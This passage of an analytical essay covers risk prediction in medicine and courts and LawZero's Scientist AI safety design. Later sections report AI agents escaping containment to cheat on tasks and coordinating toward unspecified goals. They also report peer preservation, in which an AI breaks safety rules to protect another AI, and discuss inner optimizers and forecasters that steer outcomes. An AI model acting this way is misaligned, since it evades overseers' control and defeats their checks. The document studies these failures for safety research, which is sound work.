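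van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the people it helped most.

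Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast tumours. With radiotherapy, 60 of the patients with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast tumours survive for six months. Without it, only 20 of those with fast tumours do. The centre tests the model with a standard measure, the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

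| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Total survivors | 100 | 80 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model appears to have improved, because the difference between the two groups has grown.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and reject a model that helps patients. Suppose a model finds one group with a 40% risk of a heart attack and an equally large group with a 20% risk, and doctors give the first group a drug that halves its risk. Both groups now have a 20% risk, so the AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.5, no better than chance. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would withdraw this model even though it helped prevent heart attacks, while keeping the cancer model.

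A calibration check would show that something had changed at the cancer centre, because the model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survive. It would also show a change for the heart model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for treatment decisions. If the forecast for each group matches both the old and new outcomes, the outcomes haven't changed.

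These results cover a simple case, in which doctors used to treat everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. In that case, a hospital can tell from the change in AUC whether the model did harm only if it also knows the old treatment policy and whether the predicted event is good or bad for patients. In general, it has to compare what happens to patients with and without the model, ideally in a randomised trial. For the cancer centre, that comparison would include both the side effects that patients with fast tumours avoided and the months of life they lost, and someone would have to decide how to weigh them.

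## What happens when officials and doctors use predictions

Under the division-of-labour version of the separation claim, a forecast should improve the user's beliefs, and her own values should then determine her decision. Either step can fail even when the forecast is accurate. A trial that compares the patients of doctors with and without access to a model measures the combined effect of the forecasts and how doctors use them. Most of the evidence comes from American courts, where many judges see risk scores and their decisions are on record.

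### The case for predictions in bail

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* whether a model could make these decisions better than New York City's judges did.

The main difficulty was that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with identical records and jails 20 who are visibly drunk in court. If 16 of the other 80 fail to return for trial, a model trained on released defendants will estimate the risk for people with this record at 0.2. But if 12 of the 20 in jail would also have failed to return, the true risk across all 100 is 0.28.

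Kleinberg and colleagues could compare a model with judges because New York assigns cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Researchers can have the model pick ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The model then releases 80 people, as the strict judge did, and the outcome is known for all of them because the lenient judge released them. If they committed fewer crimes than the 80 the strict judge released, the model was better at choosing whom to jail.

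In one simulation, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Anyone who dislikes both crime and jailing should see either result as an improvement, however they weigh one against the other.

But Kleinberg and colleagues warned that judges may have goals the model leaves out, such as preventing violent crime or reducing racial inequality. When they checked these two goals in simulations, every category of crime fell, and racial disparities could fall at the same time. Such checks cover only the goals researchers think of. For example, a judge who is deliberately lenient with teenagers, who reoffend often, will look like a bad forecaster if researchers don't consider that goal.

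### Error, private information or different values

Suppose a model gives a defendant a 0.2 risk of failing to return to court, and the judge jails him although she releases most people with that score. She may have overestimated the risk. She may have information that the model wasn't given, for example that he has just lost his home. Or she may accept the 0.2 but consider a missed trial so serious in his case that her threshold for jailing him is 0.1. She should rely more on the model if she made an error, but if she has different values, doing so would mean giving up a decision that is hers to make under the separation claim.

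One way to separate these explanations is to compare judge and model at the same release rate. A judge who is merely stricter than the model should do as well as the model would if it released equally few people. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) made this comparison in a large mid-Atlantic city whose judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendations. Misconduct before trial was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did worse than they would have by overriding it at random.

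The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they used private information well. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

This comparison accounts for differences in overall strictness, but not for a judge who accepts more risk from some defendants than from others. Angelova and colleagues respond that they found similar results within groups defined by age, race or charge, and that the law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. By that standard, leniency for any other reason is a mistake. But the legislature set the standard, and a judge may depart from it deliberately.

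Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, gave judges more benefit of the doubt. They allowed a judge any private information at all, and let her threshold vary with characteristics such as a defendant's age and race. Among defendants who share those characteristics, she should release everyone whose risk is below her threshold and jail everyone above it. So no set of people she releases should fail to appear more often than a set she jails would have. Suppose 40% of the released defendants in the model's riskiest tenth fail to appear, while at most 30% of the jailed defendants in its safest tenth would have done so. No threshold fits both figures, whatever she learned in court. (The 30% limit comes from lenient judges, who released similar people.)

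At least 20% of the city's 25 busiest judges failed this test. They treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike.

The test works only because it assumes limits on what judges care about. Rambachan and Ludwig point out that if a judge's values could depend on everything about a case, any pattern of decisions would be consistent with accurate forecasts. Savage's theory has the same weakness when utility depends on the state. The data used in the test don't record, for example, whether a defendant is married. If married defendants missed court more often, and a judge thought jail did more harm to their families, she could fail the test without misjudging anyone's risk.

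Researchers can narrow the possibilities further by examining the information the judge had. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a randomised trial in Utah, where judges make the first release decision from paper files alone. The researchers obtained those files, so judges there have much less private information that could explain a departure from the score. Asking people for their own forecasts also helps separate error from values, but few courts do this.

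### What judges did with the scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies. A low score came with a recommendation against jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just on either side of the cut-off. Those who barely qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed the recommendation in fewer than half of the cases where it applied. Overall incarceration didn't change, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

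This was partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants, who had some of the highest scores. The chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it would have risen by 15 if judges had fully followed the recommendations. Virginia's judges had long given young people lighter sentences because they considered them less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac therefore think that studies like that of Kleinberg and colleagues may have mistaken some of judges' values for errors.

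The same judges also departed from the scores in ways that are harder to defend. They were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Researchers who study these departures therefore can't assume that every consistent pattern reflects a considered value.

Virginia used a separate score for sex offenders that could only raise the recommended sentence, yet sex offenders' sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection when they chose a shorter sentence. Several judges told them that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended.

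Kentucky's bail judges already received risk scores when, in June 2011, they also began to receive a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants with low or moderate scores. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%. Since the scores had not changed, Albright argues that the recommendation changed the consequences of a mistake for judges, who could now share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a violent crime.

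For example, suppose a judge counts needless money bail as a loss of 1 and a release that goes wrong as a loss of 4, half of it from damage to her own reputation. By the threshold formula, she requires money bail when the risk is above 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. If the recommendation removes the damage to her reputation, her threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.33, and she releases defendants with risks between 0.2 and 0.33 without money bail, even though her beliefs about them haven't changed.

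A score without a recommendation may have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a model in which a high risk score acts as an implicit recommendation and users choose the safe action too often. Judges can also use scores selectively. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny cited risk scores to justify punitive decisions in pretrial hearings.

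Elsewhere, risk scores have had very little effect on decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge a risk assessment and a recommendation whenever the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) covers the first 1,891 cases. Defendants went home without paying bail in 705 of the 948 cases with the assessment and 705 of the 943 without it.

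*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same experiment. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it, and in 24.5% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following it automatically would have made them less accurate, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would not have misbehaved. The recommendation combined the risk scores with the county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, so a judge who rejected it could have been rejecting the county's values rather than the forecast.

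Child welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, also mostly kept to their own views. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues transcribed team discussions of 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Randomly selected teams saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years. They paid attention to very high and very low scores and largely ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on the family's history and left out context. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. By the workers' account, they had information that the score lacked, but the transcripts can't show whether it improved their decisions.

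### Whether a score changes how people weigh risk

A judge who sees a risk score might update her estimate of the risk but give it the same weight as before. Or the score might make risk seem more important to her than the defendant's liberty or job. Green and Chen (2020) write in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that courts and policymakers who support these tools assume that only the estimate changes.

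Green and Chen tested this with 2,140 Americans recruited online. About half considered whether to jail defendants before trial, and the others considered applications for government home-improvement loans. Only some people in each group saw a risk score. Three-quarters made decisions, and the rest estimated the risks and could earn a bonus for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. Green and Chen used the estimates to work out what risk the decision makers probably had in mind, because asking the decision makers directly would have drawn their attention to risk.

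| | Bail, no score | Bail, score shown | Loans, no score | Loans, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Quality of estimates (1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Jailed or refused a loan | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |

The score made people think loan applicants were much safer, but they refused loans about as often as they did without it. When people estimated the risk at 30%, they refused 8.7% of applicants without the score and 18.8% with it. Green and Chen calculated that the overall refusal rate would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had changed only the risk estimates. The change in how people weighed risk raised the rate to 23.2%.

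In the bail cases, seeing the score made people more sensitive to differences in risk. Each ten-point increase in estimated risk multiplied the odds of jail by 2.39 with the score, compared with 1.82 without it. Green and Chen calculated that this widened the gap in jailing rates between Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. People didn't seem to notice the change, because those who had seen a score were less likely to say that decisions should depend on risk.

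Another possible explanation for the loan result is that people copied the lower numbers from the score without feeling any safer about the applicants, so that "24%" meant to them roughly what "38%" had meant before. Their decisions would then stay about the same, as they did, and the calculation would show a change in values that never happened. The participants also weren't officials, though Green and Chen cite evidence that judges and financial professionals have many of the same biases. The experiment is good evidence that better estimates don't automatically lead to the decisions one would expect, but weaker evidence that the users' values changed.

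### Patients who state their own values

Judges rarely have to say how bad they consider each kind of error, but doctors can ask patients how bad they consider each outcome. A woman who has had one caesarean can plan another or try for a vaginal birth, which may end in an unplanned caesarean. *The DiAMOND trial protocol* (Montgomery, 2004) describes a British trial of two decision aids for women facing this choice. One was a computer program in which each woman rated the possible outcomes. The program combined her ratings with the probabilities and showed her which option had the higher expected utility.

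Suppose a woman rates a vaginal birth at 90 out of 100, a planned caesarean at 70 and an unplanned one at 40. If p is the probability that an attempted vaginal birth will succeed, she should try when

90p + 40(1 − p) > 70,

which means when p is above 0.6. Another woman gives the caesareans the same ratings but a vaginal birth only 75, so her threshold is about 0.86. If both have a predicted chance of 0.7, the first should try for a vaginal birth and the second should plan a caesarean. Vankan, Schoorel and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of the use of a decision aid*, studied an aid that includes an individual prediction of p. They note that many women are poorly informed about the choice because their carers fear a rise in caesareans, which puts the carers' values in place of the women's.

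Alan Montgomery and colleagues published the results of the British trial in 2007. Of the women who had used the program, 37% gave birth vaginally, compared with 30% of those who had received usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. A later review, *The effectiveness of decision aids for pregnancy related decision-making*, reports that the program lowered women's scores for conflict about the decision by about 4 points out of 100. These scores measure how sure and well informed the women felt, so the drop is only indirect evidence that their choices matched their values.

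Patients' values may count only in close cases. British family doctors interviewed for *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice* used a heart-disease risk calculator to help decide whether to prescribe medication. Most used borderline results to start a discussion with the patient. One doctor would let a patient who was keen to change her habits try that first, but would lean towards prescribing for someone who felt unable to change. A patient whose risk is far above the guideline threshold for medication may never hear that the threshold depends on values.

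Cancer specialists in *Implementation of a Personalized Risk Model for Lymph Node Metastasis* mostly agreed that the acceptable risk differs between patients. Some still worried that patients who saw an exact percentage would ask for surgery when their doctors thought the risk was too low to justify it. They accepted in principle that the model should estimate the risk and the patient should decide whether it is acceptable, but they hesitated when the patient might make a choice they disagreed with.

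Trials of language models have mostly tested accuracy. In 2025 Ethan Goh and colleagues had 92 physicians decide how to manage patients in written cases, and those who could consult GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who could not. Experts had written the marking scheme, so physicians scored higher by agreeing with the experts' trade-offs as well as their facts.

The same year, Robert Korom and colleagues tested an assistant based on GPT-4o in 39,849 visits to Kenyan clinics. It marked each step of a visit green, yellow or red, and clinicians had to look at red warnings before continuing. Reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the assistant. The clinicians made the final decisions, but the developers had chosen the threshold for a red warning, as with the surgeon's screen in the first section.

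*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a 2026 review, recommends that patients state their own priorities. It also recommends that AI not infer those priorities from demographic data or rank options in a way that hides value judgments.

### What the law assumes

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as the scores don't determine the sentence. The European Union's AI Act also assumes that people can consult a system's output without letting it decide for them, and it sets more detailed requirements. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,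 training and authority. In courts, according to the Act's preamble, "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under its original timetable, these duties were to apply to listed uses, including many in courts and public benefits, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

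Article 14 also requires that overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) divides this into overlooking problems that the system didn't flag and acting on its mistakes despite other evidence. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a machine's good advice. The judges who would have done better by overriding at random show that the power to reverse an output can make decisions worse. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to tell the overseer which cost ratio a recommendation is based on, so she could meet all its conditions while applying someone else's values.

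European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied only a probability that a person would repay, and lenders had the formal authority to decide whether to lend. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Like the division-of-labour version, this test depends on what users do with a prediction.

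### When users' values governed the decision

Nearly all the judges, doctors and child welfare workers in these studies had the final say, so that can't explain why they followed their own values in some decisions and not others. Virginia's judges could spare young defendants for a reason that their courts had long accepted and that didn't depend on the score. The women in the British trial rated the outcomes themselves before the program compared the options. In both cases, people could state their values separately from the prediction and act on them without being penalised.

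Kentucky's judges, by contrast, based their decisions partly on who would take the blame. A probability alone would not have protected them from that pressure. The recommendation did, but it also included the legislature's view of how much risk was acceptable. That may be a good arrangement in a democracy, since judges are supposed to apply the law's priorities, but it divides the work between the model and the legislature and leaves less of the value judgment to the judge.

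People can therefore leave prediction to a system and make the value judgments themselves, but giving a person the final decision isn't enough to achieve this division of labour. Achieving it also doesn't guarantee better results. Virginia's judges kept to their own view of young offenders, which is partly why the state gained little of the improvement in public safety that had seemed possible with the scores.

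## Training a predictor to have no preferences

Judges see risk scores from small statistical models, which nobody suspects of preferring that defendants go to jail. Developers can't assume that large language models also lack preferences, because these models learn from text written by people who have them. The most detailed defence of the claim that a predictor can lack preferences about outcomes concerns the Scientist AI from LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025.

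### Predicting people who have goals

Before developers turn it into a chatbot, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. Fornasiere and colleagues agree that such a model isn't goal-directed as a predictor. But it predicts the words of people who have goals. If a text begins as a tenant's letter asking for more time to pay, the most accurate continuation is a plea to the landlord. If a program sends the letter, the system as a whole has pursued the tenant's goal, whether or not the model has goals of its own. In 2022 a researcher writing as janus called such models simulators, to distinguish them from the characters they produce.

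In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked whether people could use such a model safely by choosing carefully what it predicts. A user might supply the opening of a brilliant paper on AI safety and let the model predict the rest. But the model may infer that an AI wrote the paper, especially if the work seems beyond any human author. It would then predict what that AI would have written. If that AI was malicious, the text could be harmful even though the model predicted accurately and had no motive of its own.

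Some newer evidence suggests that models pick up goals from text. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites an Anthropic finding that training models on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes them more likely to reproduce it. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could also explain peer preservation, in which an AI breaks safety rules to protect another AI. Bengio made the same argument in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, saying that protecting other AIs doesn't obviously help a model earn reward but is what a person might do.

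This is suggestive, but the most advanced models have also gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results, so their behaviour doesn't show which stage of training caused it. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents from 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and worked together towards goals nobody had specified. These incidents don't show which stage was the cause either. Bengio blames both stages, and the Scientist AI would change both.

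### From what people say to what is true

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The first step, which LawZero calls contextualization, is to rewrite claims in the training data as statements about who made them. For example, "Antibiotics cleared up my cold" becomes "a user of this forum wrote in March that antibiotics cleared up her cold", which is true even if the original claim is false. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proved theorems get a different form that marks them as facts.

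The model then has to explain the records. To explain why someone said that antibiotics cure colds, it must also assign a probability to that claim being true. The claim is a hidden variable, meaning something that never appears in the data as fact.

Suppose the model starts with a 20% probability that antibiotics cure colds. Colds clear up on their own, so many people who take antibiotics will praise them in forum posts whether or not the drugs work. Say these posts are 90% likely if the claim is true and 80% likely if it is false. By Bayes' rule, they raise the probability only to 22%. The model then gets measurements from a trial in which patients recovered no faster with antibiotics. If these results are 5% likely when the claim is true and 90% likely when it is false, the probability drops to about 1.5%. A model trained only to continue the forum's text would predict more praise for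 antibiotics.

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating on all the data. Nobody can calculate these exactly, so a neural network, the Predictor, learns to approximate them. A second component, the Explainer, suggests a few hidden facts relevant to a question. The Predictor assigns probabilities to those facts and averages over them.

Somebody has to decide which statements to enter as facts, and this raises Rudner's problem again because entering a statement as a fact means accepting it. Bengio and colleagues reduce the risk by treating nearly everything, including scientific theories, as something a source said. But their examples of facts include "The Earth orbits the Sun", and LawZero's include that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer, which is neither a measurement nor a theorem. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small share of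 errors would make little difference, because the verified facts mainly teach the model the form in which people can later ask about the truth.

Moral claims are harder to treat neutrally. Critics might object that contextualization has to take a side on whether "torture is wrong" can be true. Bengio and colleagues reply that everyone can accept the record "A said that torture is wrong", whatever they think about morality, and that if moral claims do have truth values, the model is not guaranteed to find them. This reply works for the record, but the Explainer must also have a variable for whether each asserted claim is true, while a preference such as "Red is the best color" gets no such variable. The designers therefore have to classify "torture is wrong" as either a claim or a preference.

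The model must also extend the factual form from mathematics and science to subjects such as politics, where almost all its training data are claims. "X is true" might come to mean "experts would say X", which would fit most of the data nearly as well. Bengio (2025) said in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that he had arguments that this change in meaning wouldn't happen, but he couldn't completely rule it out. There is also no published method yet for contextualizing the data, and Bengio and colleagues specify only the requirements for one.

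### Training that takes no account of consequences

Contextualization should keep the model from copying people's goals, but the model could still acquire new ones during training. Consequence invariance should prevent this by requiring that training never select a predictor for the effects its predictions have on the world. Developers train on a fixed set of past records. They may not reward the model for what happens after its release, or choose between saved versions by checking which one's forecasts came true in use. The requirement rules out one of the routes to self-fulfilling forecasts that Hudson listed.

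If developers observe the effects of the forecasts, they may add those effects as ordinary records to the data for a new training run. Even if every run obeyed the rule, a company could still abandon designs whose forecasts displeased its customers and keep the others. It would then be selecting designs, from one run to the next, for the consequences of their forecasts.

In Bengio and colleagues' mathematical version, training must treat two futures alike if they differ only in ways that the model's starting probabilities can't distinguish. Their example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the forecast probability of "up" is between 0.25 and 0.75, it becomes the true probability. A forecaster could steer the number to 5 by forecasting 0.75 whenever it is below 5 and 0.25 whenever it is above. An invariant forecaster can't do this, because up and down are mirror images.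 If it forecasts 0.75 for "up" at 3, it must forecast 0.75 for "down" at −3, which pushes the number away from 5.

Bengio and colleagues point out that steering towards 0 passes this test because 0 is its own mirror image. By the same reasoning, always pushing the number away from 0 passes too. A forecaster that did this would have an expected squared error of about 0.19 at each step away from 0, compared with 0.25 for one that always said 0.5. So a predictor could pass the mirror test while steering the world to make its own task easier. Only the informal rule, that nothing in training may reward steering, prevents this. Bengio and colleagues proved that the posterior is invariant, but they leave to future work exactly how the informal rule relates to the mathematical one.

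### Forecasts as actions

A predictor trained this way must still be able to forecast the effects of its own announcements. Bengio and colleagues treat each announcement as an action that somebody might take. For the newspaper that forecasts bank runs, the model would answer questions such as "If the newspaper announces 0.5, how likely is a run?" Each question has one correct answer, and the model gains nothing from any particular announcement. Separate code, called the scaffold, then looks for the fixed points, which in this example are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

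This avoids rewarding the forecaster for declaring that a run is certain. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, the system can also give readers a forecast that is correct after publication. But the model has to predict correctly what would happen after announcements that nobody has made, and Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such questions accurately an open problem.

The scaffold still has to choose one of the three forecasts, and LawZero's researchers have suggested different rules. Bengio and colleagues would let it prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which is 0.1. Fornasiere and colleagues mention choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the least committal forecast about the future. That would be 0.6, the closest to even odds, and it would make a run six times as likely as 0.1 would. This rule keeps preferences out of the scaffold but leaves savers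 at greater risk. The lowest-harm rule also has problems. In Bengio's own example, voters trust the AI so much that whichever candidate it names will win, so a scaffold that chose the less harmful forecast would be choosing the government.

### The safety bound

Even if the posterior has no preferences, a partly trained network only approximates it. Bengio and colleagues therefore estimate the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They assume that the scaffold includes a guardrail, which uses the same Predictor to estimate how much giving an answer, compared with giving none, would raise the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), of some harmful event H. The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase is at least a threshold α. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would make at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but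 also a 30% chance of harm from releasing that figure, so the user gets no answer.

A predictor counts as dangerous if the whole system, guardrail included, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit called A_safe. The central theorem is that, at any point in training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Bengio and colleagues define R_shell and C_bad by sorting predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that all the predictors in a band are about equally far from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks' parameters are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the share of dangerous predictors in a band.

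For example, suppose that at most one in a billion untrained networks in any band is dangerous (R_shell), and that training multiplies that share by at most 1,000 (C_bad). The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million. Training can move a network into any band, but in every band the chance that it is dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the overall chance can't be higher. If C_bad were a billion, the limit would be 1, and the theorem would not rule out any level of risk.

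| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound follows if C_bad limits the effect of training | Proved |
| The Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| R_shell is tiny | Argued |
| C_bad is small | Argued |
| The guardrail would be safe enough if it used the exact posterior | Assumed |
| The model understands factual statements in every field | Assumed, with supporting arguments |
| Developers can contextualize the training data | Stated as requirements |

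The argument for a tiny R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to allow serious harm. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They call the figure illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

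But mistakes often have a common cause. If a single faulty mechanism made one in a million networks in some band underrate psychological harm in every conversation, R_shell would be at least one in a million, however many mistakes the harm required. The case for a tiny R_shell therefore depends on how rare such mechanisms are, which we can't determine by counting mistakes.

The argument for a small C_bad is that training never rewards a network for being dangerous, so it could favour dangerous networks only by accident. Such an accident might not be very unlikely, because training favours mechanisms that help with many questions at once, perhaps including a general model of how people plan and deceive. Trained networks may therefore differ greatly from random ones with the same loss. Nobody can directly compute C_bad or R_shell. Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow bands for dangerous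 predictors, which could refute a claim that R_shell is small but couldn't confirm it.

The theorem also defines danger by the posterior rather than by the facts. If the data contain no sign that a new chemical is toxic, a predictor that approves it isn't dangerous in this sense. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes either. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and "not an absolute guarantee".

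### Knowledge the model keeps to itself

A model might contain the information that an action is dangerous and still output that it is safe. Alignment researchers call the problem of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge". It is usually hard because nobody knows where in the network to look. Bengio and colleagues answer that the Scientist AI's reasoning consists partly of hidden statements in ordinary language, so people can ask about them directly. Training also penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with one another.

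They acknowledge that this is only a partial solution, since a network could hold beliefs that it never puts into words. In a 2025 talk, Bengio described the result as an asymmetry. With enough data and computing power, people could trust the model's confident answers, but it might answer "I don't know" even when it had the relevant knowledge. A cautious guardrail can still work by blocking whatever the model is unsure about.

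A related worry is that training might produce an inner optimizer, a part of the network that pursues its own goal while the network as a whole seems to predict honestly. Bengio and colleagues reply that an inner optimizer would either show up in the explanations or have to cause many guardrail errors, and that predictors with such errors are rare in every band. This reply again relies on R_shell. The estimate most needs evidence here, because an inner optimizer is a clear example of a single mechanism that could produce thousands of errors at once.

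### Experiments, plans and agents

Some critics say a system that only observes can't learn what causes what. A blood marker and a disease may go together because the marker causes the disease, because the disease raises the marker, or because something else causes both. Doctors can test the first explanation by lowering the marker in some patients, but the Scientist AI can't run that trial.

The Predictor can learn from trials that other people have run, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that its data could include records of what any agent did and what followed. The objection is stronger when nobody has run the experiment. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit the past equally well, the system averages over them and has no drive to find out more. This makes it less useful as a scientist, but not less honest. Bengio adds that the Predictor could estimate how informative each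 experiment would be, and other parts of the system could then choose one.

Another objection is that an accurate answer can involve a dangerous plan. The statement "If we carry out this plan, we will cure cancer" may have a probability of 0.9 even if the plan includes building an uncontrollable AI. The Predictor could give that answer without any bad motive. The guardrail is supposed to withhold such answers, so safety depends on how well the Predictor forecasts the plan's other effects.

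Questions about people create a similar loophole. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good enough Predictor retains the information needed to predict the next word of a text. Someone could therefore recreate an ordinary language model, including its characters that pursue goals, by repeatedly asking for the next word. Fornasiere and colleagues would forbid public users from asking how agents behave. Taken literally, this rule would also exclude forecasts of elections and of whether a defendant will return to court.

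Bengio now wants to build agents on the Predictor. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he proposed using it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choosing an action based on those estimates. Suppose one action has a 0.9 chance of achieving the user's goal and a 0.03 chance of causing harm, while another has chances of 0.8 and 0.001. Given the same predictions, an agent that accepts any risk below 0.05 takes the first action, and one that accepts only risks below 0.01 takes the second.

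This is close to the "master" program that Tallinn warned about in 2011, with a safety test added. The known weakness is that an agent searching for effective actions may find ones whose danger the guardrail underestimates. To address this, Bengio proposes training a single network as both agent and guardrail, and keeping the agent away from actions where the guardrail is uncertain. He expects the same kind of guarantee to hold for the agent, but the published theorem doesn't cover agents. Bengio and colleagues warn that training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure the design is meant to exclude.

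The design hasn't yet had a full test. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as one that researchers were still building. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and to retrain larger existing ones, although the retrained models would lose the mathematical guarantee. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory and fear it will arrive too late.

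### The choices outside the Predictor

Even if the Predictor has no preferences, as intended, the system still needs value judgments, because someone must decide which events count as harm. Bengio and colleagues call this a normative decision that people should make, and they let designers describe H in ordinary language. When a description is ambiguous, the Predictor can average over its meanings. In the earlier example of the woman considering an operation, three definitions of harm gave probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 1. If the Predictor assigned equal probability to each definition being the one the designers meant, it would report 0.5, and a guardrail with a limit of 0.2 would block the operation. Averaging is a reasonable way to forecast what the designers meant, but it doesn't settle which kind of harm matters, and the woman might have wanted the operation.

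The guardrail's threshold and scale are also such choices. Doubling the odds of H adds the same amount to the log-odds whether the risk rises from one in a million to two in a million or from 30% to 46%. The larger rise would cause about 160,000 times as many extra cases, yet a guardrail with a single threshold treats the two alike. It also ignores the good an answer might do. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and say that other cases need separate analysis. One such case would be when a doctor urgently needs the right dose of an antidote.

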